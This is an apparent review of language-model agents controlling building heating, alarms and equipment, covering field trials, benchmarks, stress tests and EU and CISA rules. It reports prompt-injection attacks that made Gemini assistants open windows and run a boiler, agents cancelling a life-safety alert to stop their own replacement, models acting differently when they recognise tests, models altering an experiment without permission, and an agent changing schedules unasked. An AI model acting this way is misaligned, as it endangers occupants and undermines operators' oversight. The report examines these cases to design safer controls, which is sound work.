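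Tools tested in real buildings did not always get better grades. Jia and colleagues piloted a chat interface to a building's sensors, but the study was graded research-only because their model could take in only about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) at a time, too little for normal use. A tool that turns building documents into searchable data was graded near-term without a pilot because its job was narrow, people supervised it, and its developers had tested it on records from 13 real buildings. This grading seems reasonable, since a narrow job limits the damage a mistake can do.

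One reviewer assigned all the grades, and members of the review team disclose that they had helped develop that document tool. The review covers only peer-reviewed work that one database had indexed by March 2026, so it leaves out vendors' products, recent preprints and probably most failed trials.

The reviewers also divide responsibility between the model, which may interpret documents, explain readings and draft recommendations, and the people or conventional controllers that decide and act. Four studies let a model issue commands without approval, but only for comfort and other low-stakes settings, never for equipment such as emergency ventilation. Neubauer and colleagues want designers to set this division explicitly, which is good advice because a developer can give an advisory model control of equipment by adding a single tool.

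The reviewers' most important finding for owners is that the control prototypes had no formal constraint layer between the model's output and the equipment. A constraint layer is ordinary code that checks every command against fixed limits and blocks or corrects the ones that fail. The reviewers overstate the problem when they say that current prototypes also lack fallback controllers and independent sensor checks, because they elsewhere credit Hu and colleagues with a defined fallback, and Liang and colleagues with a conventional controller that enforces limits. Still, most language-model prototypes are well behind Google's data-centre AI, which had two layers of checks and a fallback in 2018.

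### The Yokohama office

Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Office-in-the-Loop*, describe the only reviewed control trial that took place in a real building. The office was a single room of 322 square metres (about 3,500 square feet) with seven heating and cooling units and an average of 18.6 people. In early 2024, GPT-4 proposed either a temperature setting or switching off for each unit every two hours during the working day.

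The model received the temperature near each unit, the unit's current setting, an estimate of its power use, the outdoor temperature and the strength of the sunlight. It also received the workers' votes on how warm they felt, from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot), and a history of earlier settings with the temperatures and votes recorded two hours after each one. In a second version of the system, a model that can read images first described a floor map showing where people were and which areas were warm.

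The software queried GPT-4 ten times for each set of settings and kept the most common answer. People then checked the settings and entered them by hand, so the model had no direct connection to the equipment. Sawada and colleagues don't report how often these people changed or rejected a setting, which would have been the best evidence of what the checks achieved.

An early test shows why the researchers didn't rely on single answers. They told GPT-4 that four rooms were at 19, 23, 25 and 20°C and asked how far to open each cooling valve to reach 22°C. In their example, GPT-4 opened the valve further in the 19°C room, which needed no cooling, than in the 23°C room. Only about 30% of the answers ranked the rooms consistently. Taking the most common of ten answers reduces random errors like this one, but not errors that the model makes every time.

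| Control method | Electricity per day | Saving | Discomfort score (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed setting of 23°C | 82.40 kWh | – | 1.180 |
| Model only | 42.92 kWh | 47.9% | 0.869 |
| Model with floor map | 53.58 kWh | 35.0% | 0.874 |

Weather doesn't explain the difference. After adjusting for outdoor temperature and the number of people present, Sawada and colleagues estimated that the model alone saved 49.5 kWh a day, more than the 39.5 kWh in the unadjusted comparison.

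The trial's weakness is its baseline, which kept all seven units at 23°C all day. GPT-4 often chose 20°C and switched several units off once the room was warm. An engineer could write a rule that does the same, but the trial didn't test one. GPT-4 therefore beat a wasteful setting, but the trial doesn't show that a building needs a language model to do so. In the trials at Trane's two sites, engineers had tuned the existing rules first, and the learned controller saved 9% and 13%.

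The trial was also short. Neubauer and colleagues give its length as about 7.5 weeks, but that includes a gap of just over two weeks between its two periods, 15 January to 9 February and 26 February to 8 March. The model worked without the floor map on 13 days. Energy use averaged 54.1 kWh a day over the whole trial, which fits the averages in the table only if the fixed setting ran on about five days, and so few days would be weak support for a figure as precise as 47.9%.

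The comfort result also has problems. The participants were members of the Mitsubishi Electric centre where two of the five researchers work, and they may well have known which method was in use. The discomfort score counted only areas where someone had voted. Without the floor map, the model had no information about people who hadn't voted, so it could switch off a unit when they were sitting nearby. Anyone who was cold but didn't vote therefore affected neither the heating nor the score.

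Adding the map let the model account for people who hadn't voted, and the saving fell from 47.9% to 35.0%. Some of the extra saving in the version without the map probably came from heating people less because they hadn't complained. An owner who copies this design should treat a missing vote as missing data and use an occupancy sensor to check whether anyone is there.

The trial had no constraint layer. The researchers gave GPT-4 a permitted range, such as 18 to 26°C, but only as an instruction in the prompt. The safeguard was the people who entered the settings. Sawada and colleagues now consider automation desirable for a whole building, and suggest formatting the model's output so that a central control system can read it. Doing that without adding a check in code would remove the trial's only safeguard.

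In a later test, the researchers gave one day's data to three newer models and asked each for settings and a formula to justify them. All three chose the same settings: four units off and three at 20°C. But GPT-4o's formula gave more weight to saving energy than to comfort, while those from OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 favored comfort. At least some of these formulas can't be the reason for the settings, so an operator shouldn't approve a command just because its explanation sounds sensible.

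### A benchmark in four homes

*Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents* (He and Jazizadeh, 2025) tested an agent that had to work out which task a person wanted, whereas the Yokohama model had one narrow task. The agent used GPT-4o, a month of real energy data from each of four houses, and simulated appliances. It received 120 requests in each house, from "Turn off all kitchen appliances" to questions about next month's bill. A correct answer scored one point and a partly correct answer half a point.

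| Task | Average score | What an error can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Device status and control | 86% | Equipment is in the wrong state immediately |
| Scheduling | 74% | Equipment does the wrong thing later, perhaps with nobody watching |
| Cost estimates | 49% | A figure is wrong, which does no harm until someone acts on it |

These scores include half points for partly correct answers, and only 21 of the 80 answers about cost (26%) were fully correct. The 86% score for devices comes from 100 requests, of which between 72 and 86 could have been handled fully correctly. Those requests also included questions, such as whether a light is on, which are easier and safer than commands.

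Some cost estimates were wrong because the agent counted electricity from solar panels as an expense instead of a credit, or used the cooling system's record for a question about winter heating. The low score for scheduling came partly from the simulation, which didn't always return a complete list of schedules. He and Jazizadeh reasonably don't blame the model for that, but real building systems return incomplete data too. An agent that can't tell an incomplete list from a complete one may create a schedule that conflicts with an existing one.

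A wrong cost estimate becomes more serious if the same agent uses it to decide when to run equipment. An agent that treats solar power as an expense, for instance, might move car charging from midday to the evening peak. Owners should therefore have ordinary code calculate the costs and use the language model only to explain them.

Some answers that the researchers praised raise concerns about control. One person asked the agent to recommend an energy-saving schedule. It proposed new times, then changed the devices' schedules without being asked. Another person asked it to turn off the television when nobody was in the room. The house had no television on its list, so the agent scheduled changes to the lights and air conditioning instead. He and Jazizadeh call this "notable adaptability". In an office, an operator might never learn that the agent had replaced an impossible command with a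 different one.

The agent handled other requests well. It declined to turn on a kettle that was offline, and asked what time someone went to bed before scheduling the air conditioning. Its instructions required it to fetch the list of devices and check the target device's current state before each command, which helped stop it from inventing equipment.

The researchers had told the agent to classify every request before acting, but it did so in only about 60% of cases. Skipping that step was often harmless for simple questions, but if the skipped step had been to ask the operator for approval, the agent would have acted without it. An approval step should therefore be part of the software that runs the tools, and a session meant only for advice should have no tool that can change a schedule.

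### Language models working with conventional controllers

Some researchers avoid many of these problems by not letting the language model set the final command directly. In *Large Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control*, Demirel, Fernengel and colleagues had a language model supervise four learned controllers in a simulated house. Every five minutes, each controller proposed how hard to run the heat pump, and the language model either picked one proposal or blended two.

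With this design, the worst the language model can do at any one step is pick the worst of the four proposals, since it can't make up a setting of its own. If its reply is invalid twice in a row, one of the learned controllers takes over. That fallback responds only to malformed replies, so a poor choice in the correct format is still carried out. Repeatedly switching between controllers could also wear out the heat pump, even if each proposal is acceptable by itself.

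The best combination scored up to 5.1% higher than the best learned controller alone, a gain of about 10 points on a typical score of about 200 for a simulated day. In the runs used to tune the language models, daily scores had a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 25 points, and each setting ran for only five days, so this gain could easily depend on which days were simulated. The prompt also listed the immediate score that each proposal was expected to earn. A fairer baseline would be a one-line program that always picks the proposal with the highest expected score, because the comparison would show whether the language model adds anything.

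Zhong, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Control Framework Integrating Large Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the order. Their language model, trained on a building's past operation, first narrows the fan speeds allowed in each zone. A learned controller then chooses among those speeds. In a simulated seven-zone office, this arrangement left a predicted 7.3% of occupants uncomfortable. Calculated from the paper's figures, the share was about 12% for the learned controller that kept occupants most comfortable on its own, and about 16% for the best language model alone.

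That is decent evidence against using a language model as the only controller, though it comes from one simulated office. The language model's list is not a safety limit, because the model generates a new list every five minutes and each one can be wrong in a different way. An engineer can read and test a fixed limit such as "never below 18°C". A model trained on ordinary days might also exclude the fan speed that an unusual day requires. Zhong and colleagues use the list to help the learned controller search efficiently, which it does better than it would serve as a safeguard.

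Neubauer and colleagues describe a design by Liang and colleagues that gives the language model less authority. A conventional controller forecasts the effects of its actions and chooses among those that satisfy fixed limits, while the language model explains the controller's decisions and suggests changes to its tuning. Liang and colleagues tested the controller in a one-week simulation. Neubauer and colleagues consider this kind of advisory role the most credible next step, provided the language model can never overrule the controller. This seems the right place for most owners to start, because the building keeps running normally if the language model fails or its provider has an outage.

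### Forge Cognition's locked mode

Honeywell's Forge Cognition, which sorted alarms at Nvidia's Voyager building, is a commercial product. Honeywell launched it in October 2026 with three modes but has not yet made the autonomous one available to customers, so the autonomous coordination described by Climate Control News is best understood as a plan.

Locking a mode is a stronger safeguard than telling an agent to wait for approval, as long as the lock stops the agent from writing to the equipment. A buyer should ask whether the lock does this, who can unlock the mode, and whether unlocking it for chilled water also unlocks it for doors.

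Google's operators asked to save energy without having to approve each change, and Honeywell's customers may well ask for the same. Owners would do better to write the conditions for autonomous control into their contracts now, before the savings become a reason to relax them.

### Whether language models are too slow

In their review, Neubauer and colleagues conclude that language models should only advise. They list response time as a barrier to direct control, because HVAC loops need decisions within a second or a few seconds. This barrier applies to the local loop that moves a valve or damper but, as they accept elsewhere, not to the supervisory controller above it.

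A language model is fast enough to choose most setpoints. He and Jazizadeh's agent took 23 seconds on average to respond, about 8% of the five-minute interval between commands at Trane's chiller plants and in both simulated hybrid systems. Settings in the Yokohama office changed every two hours because the room warmed and cooled slowly.

Occasional long delays are a bigger problem than the average delay. Two of the cost questions took that agent more than ten minutes each. A controller on a five-minute cycle would have missed at least two decisions in that time, and the reply would have been based on old readings. A setpoint that was right ten minutes ago may be wrong if a chiller has since stopped. The software between the model and the BMS should therefore set a deadline, discard any reply that misses it, and hand over to the fallback controller after a few misses.

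Language models are still too slow for anything that must respond within seconds, such as smoke control or a boiler cut-out. Interlocks and life-safety systems should handle those jobs even if language models become fast enough.

### What better models would fix

The Yokohama trial used GPT-4, and the benchmark in four homes used GPT-4o. Both models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to what a model released in late 2026 can do. A current model would probably make far fewer mistakes with units and electricity bills, and the 49% for cost estimates in particular isn't good evidence against one.

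Newer models don't always save more energy, however. Sawada and colleagues gave several of them the records from the 13 model-only days and estimated how much electricity each would have used. OpenAI's o1 would have used 5% less than GPT-4, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 would have used 15% more because it kept more units on. These estimates are rough because they were based only on whether each unit was on or off, and the models are now old. The higher estimate also doesn't show that Claude 3.5 was the worse controller, because some of the units that GPT-4 switched off may have been near people who hadn't voted.

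The missing constraint layer is a different kind of problem because the fault is in the design around the model. A better model issues fewer bad commands, but without a check in code, each remaining one still reaches the equipment. As in the calculation for interlocks, the rate of harm depends on how often the model issues a bad command and how often the protection fails to stop it.

Suppose an agent sets seven units five times a day, making 35 settings a day. If 1% are bad, the building gets a bad setting about every three days. If a better model reduces that to one in 10,000, a single building gets one about every nine months, but a company running the same agent in 1,000 buildings still gets three or four a day. Because bad settings would be so rare in each building, its operators would also have almost no practice at spotting them.

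In an office like the one in Yokohama, a basic constraint layer would take little work. A few lines of code could reject any setting outside 18 to 26°C, and a separate thermostat could restart the heating if an area became too cold. Neither would prevent an allowed but unwise action, such as switching off a unit beside someone who is slightly chilly. A better model would help with those mistakes, which are also the easiest for people to notice and correct.

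Neubauer and colleagues warn that providers can update a cloud-hosted model without telling its users, so an owner's test results may no longer apply to the model in use. The contract should fix the model version and require notice before any change.

Before each switch to a new version, the owner can run it on several weeks of the building's own records, including the hottest and coldest days, and request each decision ten times. An engineer should review any settings that differ from the old version's, or between attempts, before the new version controls anything.

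## Stress tests of language-model agents with physical controls

Better language models issue bad commands less often, so an owner has to wait longer to see one. A stress test deliberately puts the agent in a situation that might cause one, for example by giving it a hostile message to read or a reason to misuse a control. Most of these tests took place in homes, laboratories and simulations, but the agents had powers much like those of a building agent.

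### Opening windows through Gemini

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) reports 14 attacks on assistants that run on Google's Gemini models. All used prompt injection, with the hostile text placed in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. In three of the attacks, the assistant opened the windows, switched on the boiler, and turned lights on and off in a home after the user asked an ordinary question, such as what meetings were coming up. The researchers attacked only their own accounts, but an outsider would have needed just the victim's email address.

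Each attack's rating combined its harm with its ease. The harm score was the worst of four scores, for money, daily life, safety and privacy. The ease score averaged six factors, such as the skill, equipment and preparation time an attacker needs. Opening the windows was rated critical, the top rating, and the attacks involving the boiler and the lights were rated high. Ten of the 14 attacks were rated high or above.

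These ratings suit a home better than a large building. The windows got the top rating because someone could photograph the resident through them; the risk of burglary alone would have put them one step lower. The boiler and the lights got the same safety score, although a boiler that runs when it shouldn't can do far more damage in an apartment block than a light can. The owner of a large building would need to rescore the harm for each piece of equipment. The researchers rated all three attacks "very likely" based on how easy they are, and had no data on how often anyone tries them.

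The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. In a statement for the paper, Google said it now asks users to confirm risky operations, including device control. It also said it had added filters for malicious instructions, tightened its handling of suspicious links, and rerun the original attacks with many variations. Google calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed all 14.

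Nassi and colleagues estimated that their set of defences would lower the windows attack's rating from critical to medium, because an attacker would need much more skill, equipment and time. That estimate is fragile because the ease score would average 1.17, just below the 1.2 threshold for "moderately likely" on their scale. If an attacker could prepare in weeks instead of months, the average would rise to 1.33 and the rating would rise to high.

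One defence against hostile messages is to stop the assistant from operating devices once it has read material from outside. This works well in a home, where reading the calendar and opening a window are unrelated tasks. It is harder in an office, because an agent that handles tenants' complaints has to read outside messages and then act on them. One solution is to have the model that reads the complaint fill in only a short form, with a room number and "too hot" or "too cold", and let ordinary code decide on the change. A hostile message could then cause nothing worse than a false complaint.

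Google's confirmation step may also work less well in a building. Someone who has just asked about tomorrow's meetings will probably notice a request to open the windows, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that an operator who approves dozens of changes a day may miss an odd one.

*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a trial with more basic precautions. The researchers wrote each of the agent's tools by hand to keep it narrow and let the user revoke access instantly. They connected dummy devices and some real ones, such as a smart light, but nothing critical. An owner could run a first trial in the same way.

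### The trapped executive

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, tested what agents do when their instructions and circumstances, rather than an attacker, give them a reason to do harm. Each model played an email agent at a fictional company. In the most extreme scenario, an executive who plans to replace the agent gets trapped in a server room with dangerous heat and too little oxygen. An automatic alert goes to emergency services, but the agent can cancel it.

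The agent was able to cancel alerts so that it could handle drills and false alarms. Its instructions allowed it to cancel an alert only if it was certain the alarm was false, and included a warning that cancelling could affect people's safety. The instructions also gave it a goal that the executive's plans would block.

Anthropic called the scenario "extremely contrived" and said nobody should set up a model this way. Throughout the study, the researchers blocked the harmless ways for an agent to reach its goal. They also placed the important facts close together, which may have prompted the models to use them. At the time, Anthropic knew of no real case of an agent acting against its owner in this way.

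In 2026, *From 8B to Frontier*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, repeated the scenario with ten models, some of them much newer. Both studies ran the scenario 100 times per model.

| Developer | Alert cancelled, 2025 test | Alert cancelled, 2026 retest |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 94% | V3.2 100%, V4 Pro 91% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro 90%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 83% | Gemini 3.1 Pro 86%, Gemma 3 12B 85% |
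| xAI | Grok 3 Beta 85% | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.6 93%, Opus 4 65%, Sonnet 4 22%, Sonnet 3.7 about 0% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 54%, GPT-4.5 Preview 7% | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 0–1% |
| Others | – | Ministral 8B 16%, Qwen 2.5 7B 11%, Kimi K2.6 4% |

Newer models are not always safer. Over three successive versions, Anthropic's Sonnet models went from 93% to about zero, then up to 22%.

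The 2025 results also leave out some models that matter to building owners. Anthropic excluded any model that cancelled the alert more than 1% of the time in a control version of the test, which gave it no reason to let the executive die. That made sense for a study of motives, because those models had probably misunderstood the situation. But a building agent that cancels a real alarm through misunderstanding does just as much harm as one that cancels it in order to harm someone, and is surely a more likely problem.

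Written instructions made the rate much lower for some models. An instruction not to jeopardise human safety cut DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate from 91% to 10–13%. That is still more than 20 times the failure probability of the yearly-tested interlock in the earlier calculation.

### Whether the newer models recognised the test

Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test and sent urgent emails to get help for the executive. A commenter on *From 8B to Frontier* suggested that the newest Claude and GPT models might score well because they recognise tests. Anthropic had the same worry about an earlier model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In a report excerpted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company withheld the full results of this group of scenarios because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

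A model can behave very differently when it recognises a test. In the blackmail scenario from the 2025 study, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether its situation was real. It then blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it had said the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it had said it was a test. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a model's stated view may not be what drives its behaviour.

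Another, more encouraging explanation for the better scores is training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of the training meant to keep Claude 4 models harmless used conversations without tools. Training on scenarios much like the tests lowered the failure rate on those tests, but not on a broader set of checks. Training the model to give people thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas improved results on both. The comparison did not include the server room test, so it is only indirect evidence that training explains the newer models' scores.

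New scenarios test models better than ones that have been public for more than a year. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents several, and one result is relevant to human override. In a simulated AI laboratory, several models objected to an experiment and blocked or altered it without permission, but told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs. The researchers had searched for situations that produce such failures, and they warn that 20 runs are too few to rank models.

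A building agent might similarly turn the heating back up because it judged an operator's night-time temperature setting too cold for the cleaners. It might be right, but the operator may know that a contractor is working on the boiler. The agent should therefore report its objection and be unable to override the operator's command.

### Benchmarks for homes and control rooms

A benchmark scores different models on the same set of tasks. *SMH-Bench* (2026) surveys smart-home benchmarks, which test models on a range of problems, including invalid commands, abnormal device logs and events that unfold over time. Scores from different benchmarks can't be compared, because each benchmark defines "unsafe" differently.

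*Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (2026) uses HomeBench, a benchmark in which an agent should refuse commands for devices that the home doesn't have, and counts those refusals as physical safety. This definition is narrow because trying to turn on a missing oven harms nobody, while a command to unlock the front door at 3 a.m. would be valid if the door had a smart lock. *SafeAware-VH*, a benchmark introduced in *MADRA* (2025), is closer to the ordinary meaning of danger. It covers ten types of hazard, with examples such as microwaving metal or using an appliance near water.

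*HomeLoop* (2026) adds time pressure. Its agents command a robot and networked devices in a simulated home. Every action takes time and hazards keep developing on their own, so an agent that takes too many steps lets them get worse.

*NRT-Bench* (2026) may be the closest match for large buildings. In it, five agents run a simulated plant while an attacker sends them messages. The simulation tracks whether each of six safety functions is intact, degraded or lost. This is a better measure than counting bad commands, because a single bad command can ruin a plant that has withstood many others.

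Safety scores mean little without the rate of needless refusals, because an agent that refuses everything never does anything dangerous. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents in general, separates refusals justified by a policy or an approval rule from refusals of legitimate, safe requests. There is little evidence for homes. The system in *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* scored only 50.4% on simple valid commands, but that figure combines needless refusals with other mistakes.

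*PromptShield Home* (2026) tests both whether an agent acts when it should and whether it holds back when it shouldn't, using short scenes that researchers acted out in a home. Some scenes come in pairs, such as a real fall and a yoga pose. But of the 17 scenes in the main comparison, only three require action. An agent that never did anything would be right in the other 14, or 82%, even though it would fail to respond to a person who had fallen. With only three scenes that require action, a single mistake also changes the rate of wrongly blocked actions by 33 percentage points.

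An agent that controls a building can make a mistake by doing nothing, which is often the safe choice for a chatbot. For example, it might refuse to increase the ventilation in a stuffy, crowded room. Owners who write their own tests should include about as many situations that call for action as for restraint.

Stress tests should also score what the agent does to the equipment, not what it says. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) gave five models 2,304 prompts and found that they would refuse an unsafe request in conversation but carry it out when they had a tool. In the worst case, a model carried out 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. An owner who sees a model refuse a few dangerous requests in chat has therefore learned little about what it will do when it can control the doors.

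### Testing the checks around the model

Some researchers instead test the software between the agent and the equipment. *APEXA* (2026) placed five fixed checks between the agent and the motors of a laboratory X-ray instrument, then ran 50 hostile or faulty scenarios with each of four models. No unsafe motor command got through in the 200 runs. The choice of model hardly mattered because the code compares numbers with limits in the same way, regardless of which model sent the command. The result therefore covers only the dangers that someone wrote a check for.

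Safety checks are harder to write when safety depends on how several things interact. *SiLR* (2026) listed every unsafe single action in two simulations, 558 in a power grid and 11,311 in a group of buildings, and tested five checks against all of them. In the buildings, an unsafe action could overcharge a battery or overload the local supply. Only the strictest check blocked every unsafe action in both simulations. Testing every action gives much stronger evidence than sampling a few hundred, and an owner could do it for an agent with a short list of permitted commands. It would still miss harm that builds up over several individually safe steps.

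### An alarm the agent can't cancel

A stress test can prove that a failure is possible, but owners can't use it to predict how often the failure will happen, because the researchers chose the situation and nobody knows how often similar situations arise. DeepSeek V3.2 cancelled the alert every time, but it might not cancel every fire alarm in an ordinary office.

A perfect score on 100 runs is also compatible, by the 3/n rule, with a failure rate of up to 3%, even if every real emergency resembled the test. At a 3% rate, agents in the 1,000 buildings of the earlier fire-alarm example would silence one or two real alarms a year. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% would take 3,000 runs without a failure for each kind of emergency.

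The number of people left without help depends on three things:

unanswered emergencies per year = emergencies per year × chance that the agent blocks the alarm × chance that no other alarm gets through

Tests give only a rough estimate of the second factor, which can change with each new version of the model. The owner controls the third factor. The agent's failure rate matters far less if the alarm reaches the fire service by a route that the agent can't interfere with, so no agent should hold the only path to a life-safety alarm.

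The detector should signal the alarm panel, and the panel should call for help over its own connection. The agent can receive a copy of the signal and add useful details, such as which rooms were occupied. It could also be allowed to raise an extra alarm. Only a person who can go and look should be able to cancel an alarm.

An agent can also silence an alarm without cancelling it, by raising a threshold, changing the number the panel calls or leaving the system in test mode, so it should have no tools for these actions either. Similarly, agents in *NRT-Bench* can seek approval for some high-impact actions, but the simulation rejects any attempt to disable a safety system. This restriction is wise because a tired operator might approve such an attempt.

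The fictional executive also needed protection that didn't depend on messages. Whatever the agent did, a low-oxygen alarm sounding in the room would have warned him, and a door with a mechanical lever on the inside would have let him out.

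## Official guidance and law on AI in building controls

Fire and door codes bind a building's owner regardless of what software runs the building. Rules written for AI are newer. CISA and its partner agencies issued detailed but voluntary guidance in December 2025. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main duties apply to only a few of the systems in a building.

### The cybersecurity agencies' advice

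CISA, ASD's ACSC and their seven partners wrote their guidance for owners of critical infrastructure, such as dams and water treatment works. But they adopted NIST's definition of operational technology (OT), which lists building management systems, fire control systems and physical access control as examples. The advice therefore covers the kind of equipment found in an ordinary office, although the office's owner isn't the intended reader.

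The agencies advise owners to check first whether an established method would be enough. For heating, that means asking a vendor to show that its system outperforms a well-tuned schedule, rather than a fixed setting of 23°C like the one in the Yokohama trial. The agencies also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT).

The guidance also tells owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of concerns about safety and delays, but it does not forbid such control. The announcement by the NSA, one of the partners, asks for a human in the loop only for critical decisions (NSA, 2025). This is more workable, because a person cannot usefully approve a chilled-water setpoint every five minutes.

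CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer sending data out of the control network to giving the AI access to that network. In a building, the BMS would copy its readings to an outside server every few minutes, and the AI would work from the copy. Anyone who broke into the AI would have no standing connection to the chillers, but the AI couldn't write setpoints either. If an owner wants automatic control, the BMS could fetch a short list of proposed setpoints on its own schedule and reject any outside its limits. An intruder with a stolen vendor login could then do little more than propose setpoints.

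Logs should record the AI under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. If an agent shared the operator's account, nobody could tell from the logs after an incident which of them had opened a damper.

The agencies also advise owners to set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation, and to plan how to bypass or replace the AI. They suggest no numbers, so an owner could comply with a threshold as loose as the 60% violation rate in the hotel trial. The bypass plan for most buildings would fit on one page. It should name who may switch the AI off and explain how to do it and how to check that the fallback controller has taken over.

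The agencies report no trials of their advice. Their only worked example is a fictional AI that predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The only risk it lists is that staff might replace equipment too early, although a missed failure would be far worse. The agencies name BP and five technology companies as outside contributors but no fire-protection or building-engineering body, which may be why the advice offers so little on smoke fans and exit doors.

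### When the EU AI Act calls a system high-risk

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI. A building system can count as high-risk as part of a regulated product or critical infrastructure.

The product rule applies if the AI is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The listed laws cover lifts, gas appliances and pressure equipment, among other things. The infrastructure rule, in Annex III, covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

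Both rules depend on the term "safety component", which the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) revised. AI still qualifies if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property, but it now counts as performing a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks. The amendment also excludes AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

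That last exception doesn't mention property, although the main definition does. A cooling optimiser that could ruin a hall of servers without hurting anyone therefore seems to fall outside the term, but a court may have to settle the point.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples for products, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) does the same for infrastructure. Applied to buildings, they give these results:

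| The AI's job | High-risk? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an office's heating schedule | No | – |
| Tuning a gas boiler's flame, where an error could cause carbon monoxide or fire | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Controlling fire alarms in a cloud data centre designated as critical | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Controlling fire alarms in an office tower | Probably not | – |
| Timing a lift's doors | Yes | 2 August 2028 |

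### Office heating

AI that only chooses when to heat is not a safety component, because the European Commission expects its failure to cause nothing worse than discomfort or a higher bill. AI that controls the boiler's flame is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, even if its purpose is efficiency.

AI that controls a care home's heating through wireless thermostats is probably not high-risk, even though a failure could kill a resident. The Commission accepts that a thermostat can be a safety component if its failure endangers people, and losing heating in January would surely endanger care home residents. But for the AI to be high-risk, the product must also need assessment by an outside body, and makers of wireless thermostats can generally certify safety themselves.

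### Fire alarms in a cloud data centre

The European Commission gives AI that controls the fire alarms in a cloud data centre as an example of a high-risk system. As the law firm McCann FitzGerald points out in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the system is high-risk only if a national government has identified the operator as a critical entity, an organisation whose services society depends on.

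An office tower, a hotel or a block of flats would normally be outside it. The product rule is unlikely to cover them either, because the EU's law on construction products, which includes fire alarm equipment, isn't in Annex I. The Act therefore protects a data centre with a few technicians more strictly than a hotel with 300 sleeping guests. Fire codes still apply to the hotel, but they were not written for buildings controlled by language models.

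The Commission also considers backup systems when it judges whether AI in critical infrastructure is a safety component. The AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site, gives the example of a gas pipeline maintenance tool that is not high-risk, partly because the existing safety systems work independently of it. This gives owners a reason to keep an independent interlock. But an interlock that justified a lower risk class at purchase may later fail, and classification doesn't include testing it.

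### A lift

The European Commission lists AI that manages a lift's door timing and obstacle detection as a possible safety component because a malfunction could injure someone. This applies even if the maker intended the AI only to move people efficiently. EU lift law requires an outside body to assess new lifts, so the second condition is also met. AI that only decides which car answers a call would probably not count, since its mistakes mostly make people wait.

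The Commission adds that AI sold separately, as an update, an add-on or a remote service, can also be high-risk. A vendor can't avoid the rule by selling a lift's door software a year after the lift itself.

These examples could still change. The Commission published the drafts in May 2026, two months before lawmakers amended the definition, and took comments until 23 July. Its infrastructure draft counts only AI with a protective purpose, but the amended Act also counts AI whose failure would endanger people, so the final version will have to reconcile the two. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

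### The postponed dates

Duties for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in products a year later. The European Parliament and Council postponed the first to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*.

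Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so a maker that sells one lift controller in July 2028 can go on selling identical ones for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, such as those in a town hall, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

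The definition of a significant change matters a lot for LLM agents, because a vendor might replace the language model behind a product twice a year and leave everything else alone. Regulators should treat that replacement as a significant change, since it affects the product's behaviour about as much as any change a vendor can make.

### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the Act requires makers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The people in charge must be able to:

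- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system, with a button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Article 26 requires the organisation using the AI to assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The July amendment did not change either article.

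The European Parliament and Council's new wording of the EU AI Act weakened a duty that applies to AI of every risk class. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about the AI they used. Under the new wording, they must take measures to support that knowledge, but needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Because most building AI isn't high-risk, this is the Act's only training rule for most building operators.

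### Whether a required human is an effective one

A law can require a person to oversee an AI system, but it can't ensure that they notice problems. The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias addresses only part of this, because in Skitka's experiments teaching people about the bias didn't help when the aid gave no alert. In the same guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend human approval and warn that staff may come to rely on AI too much.

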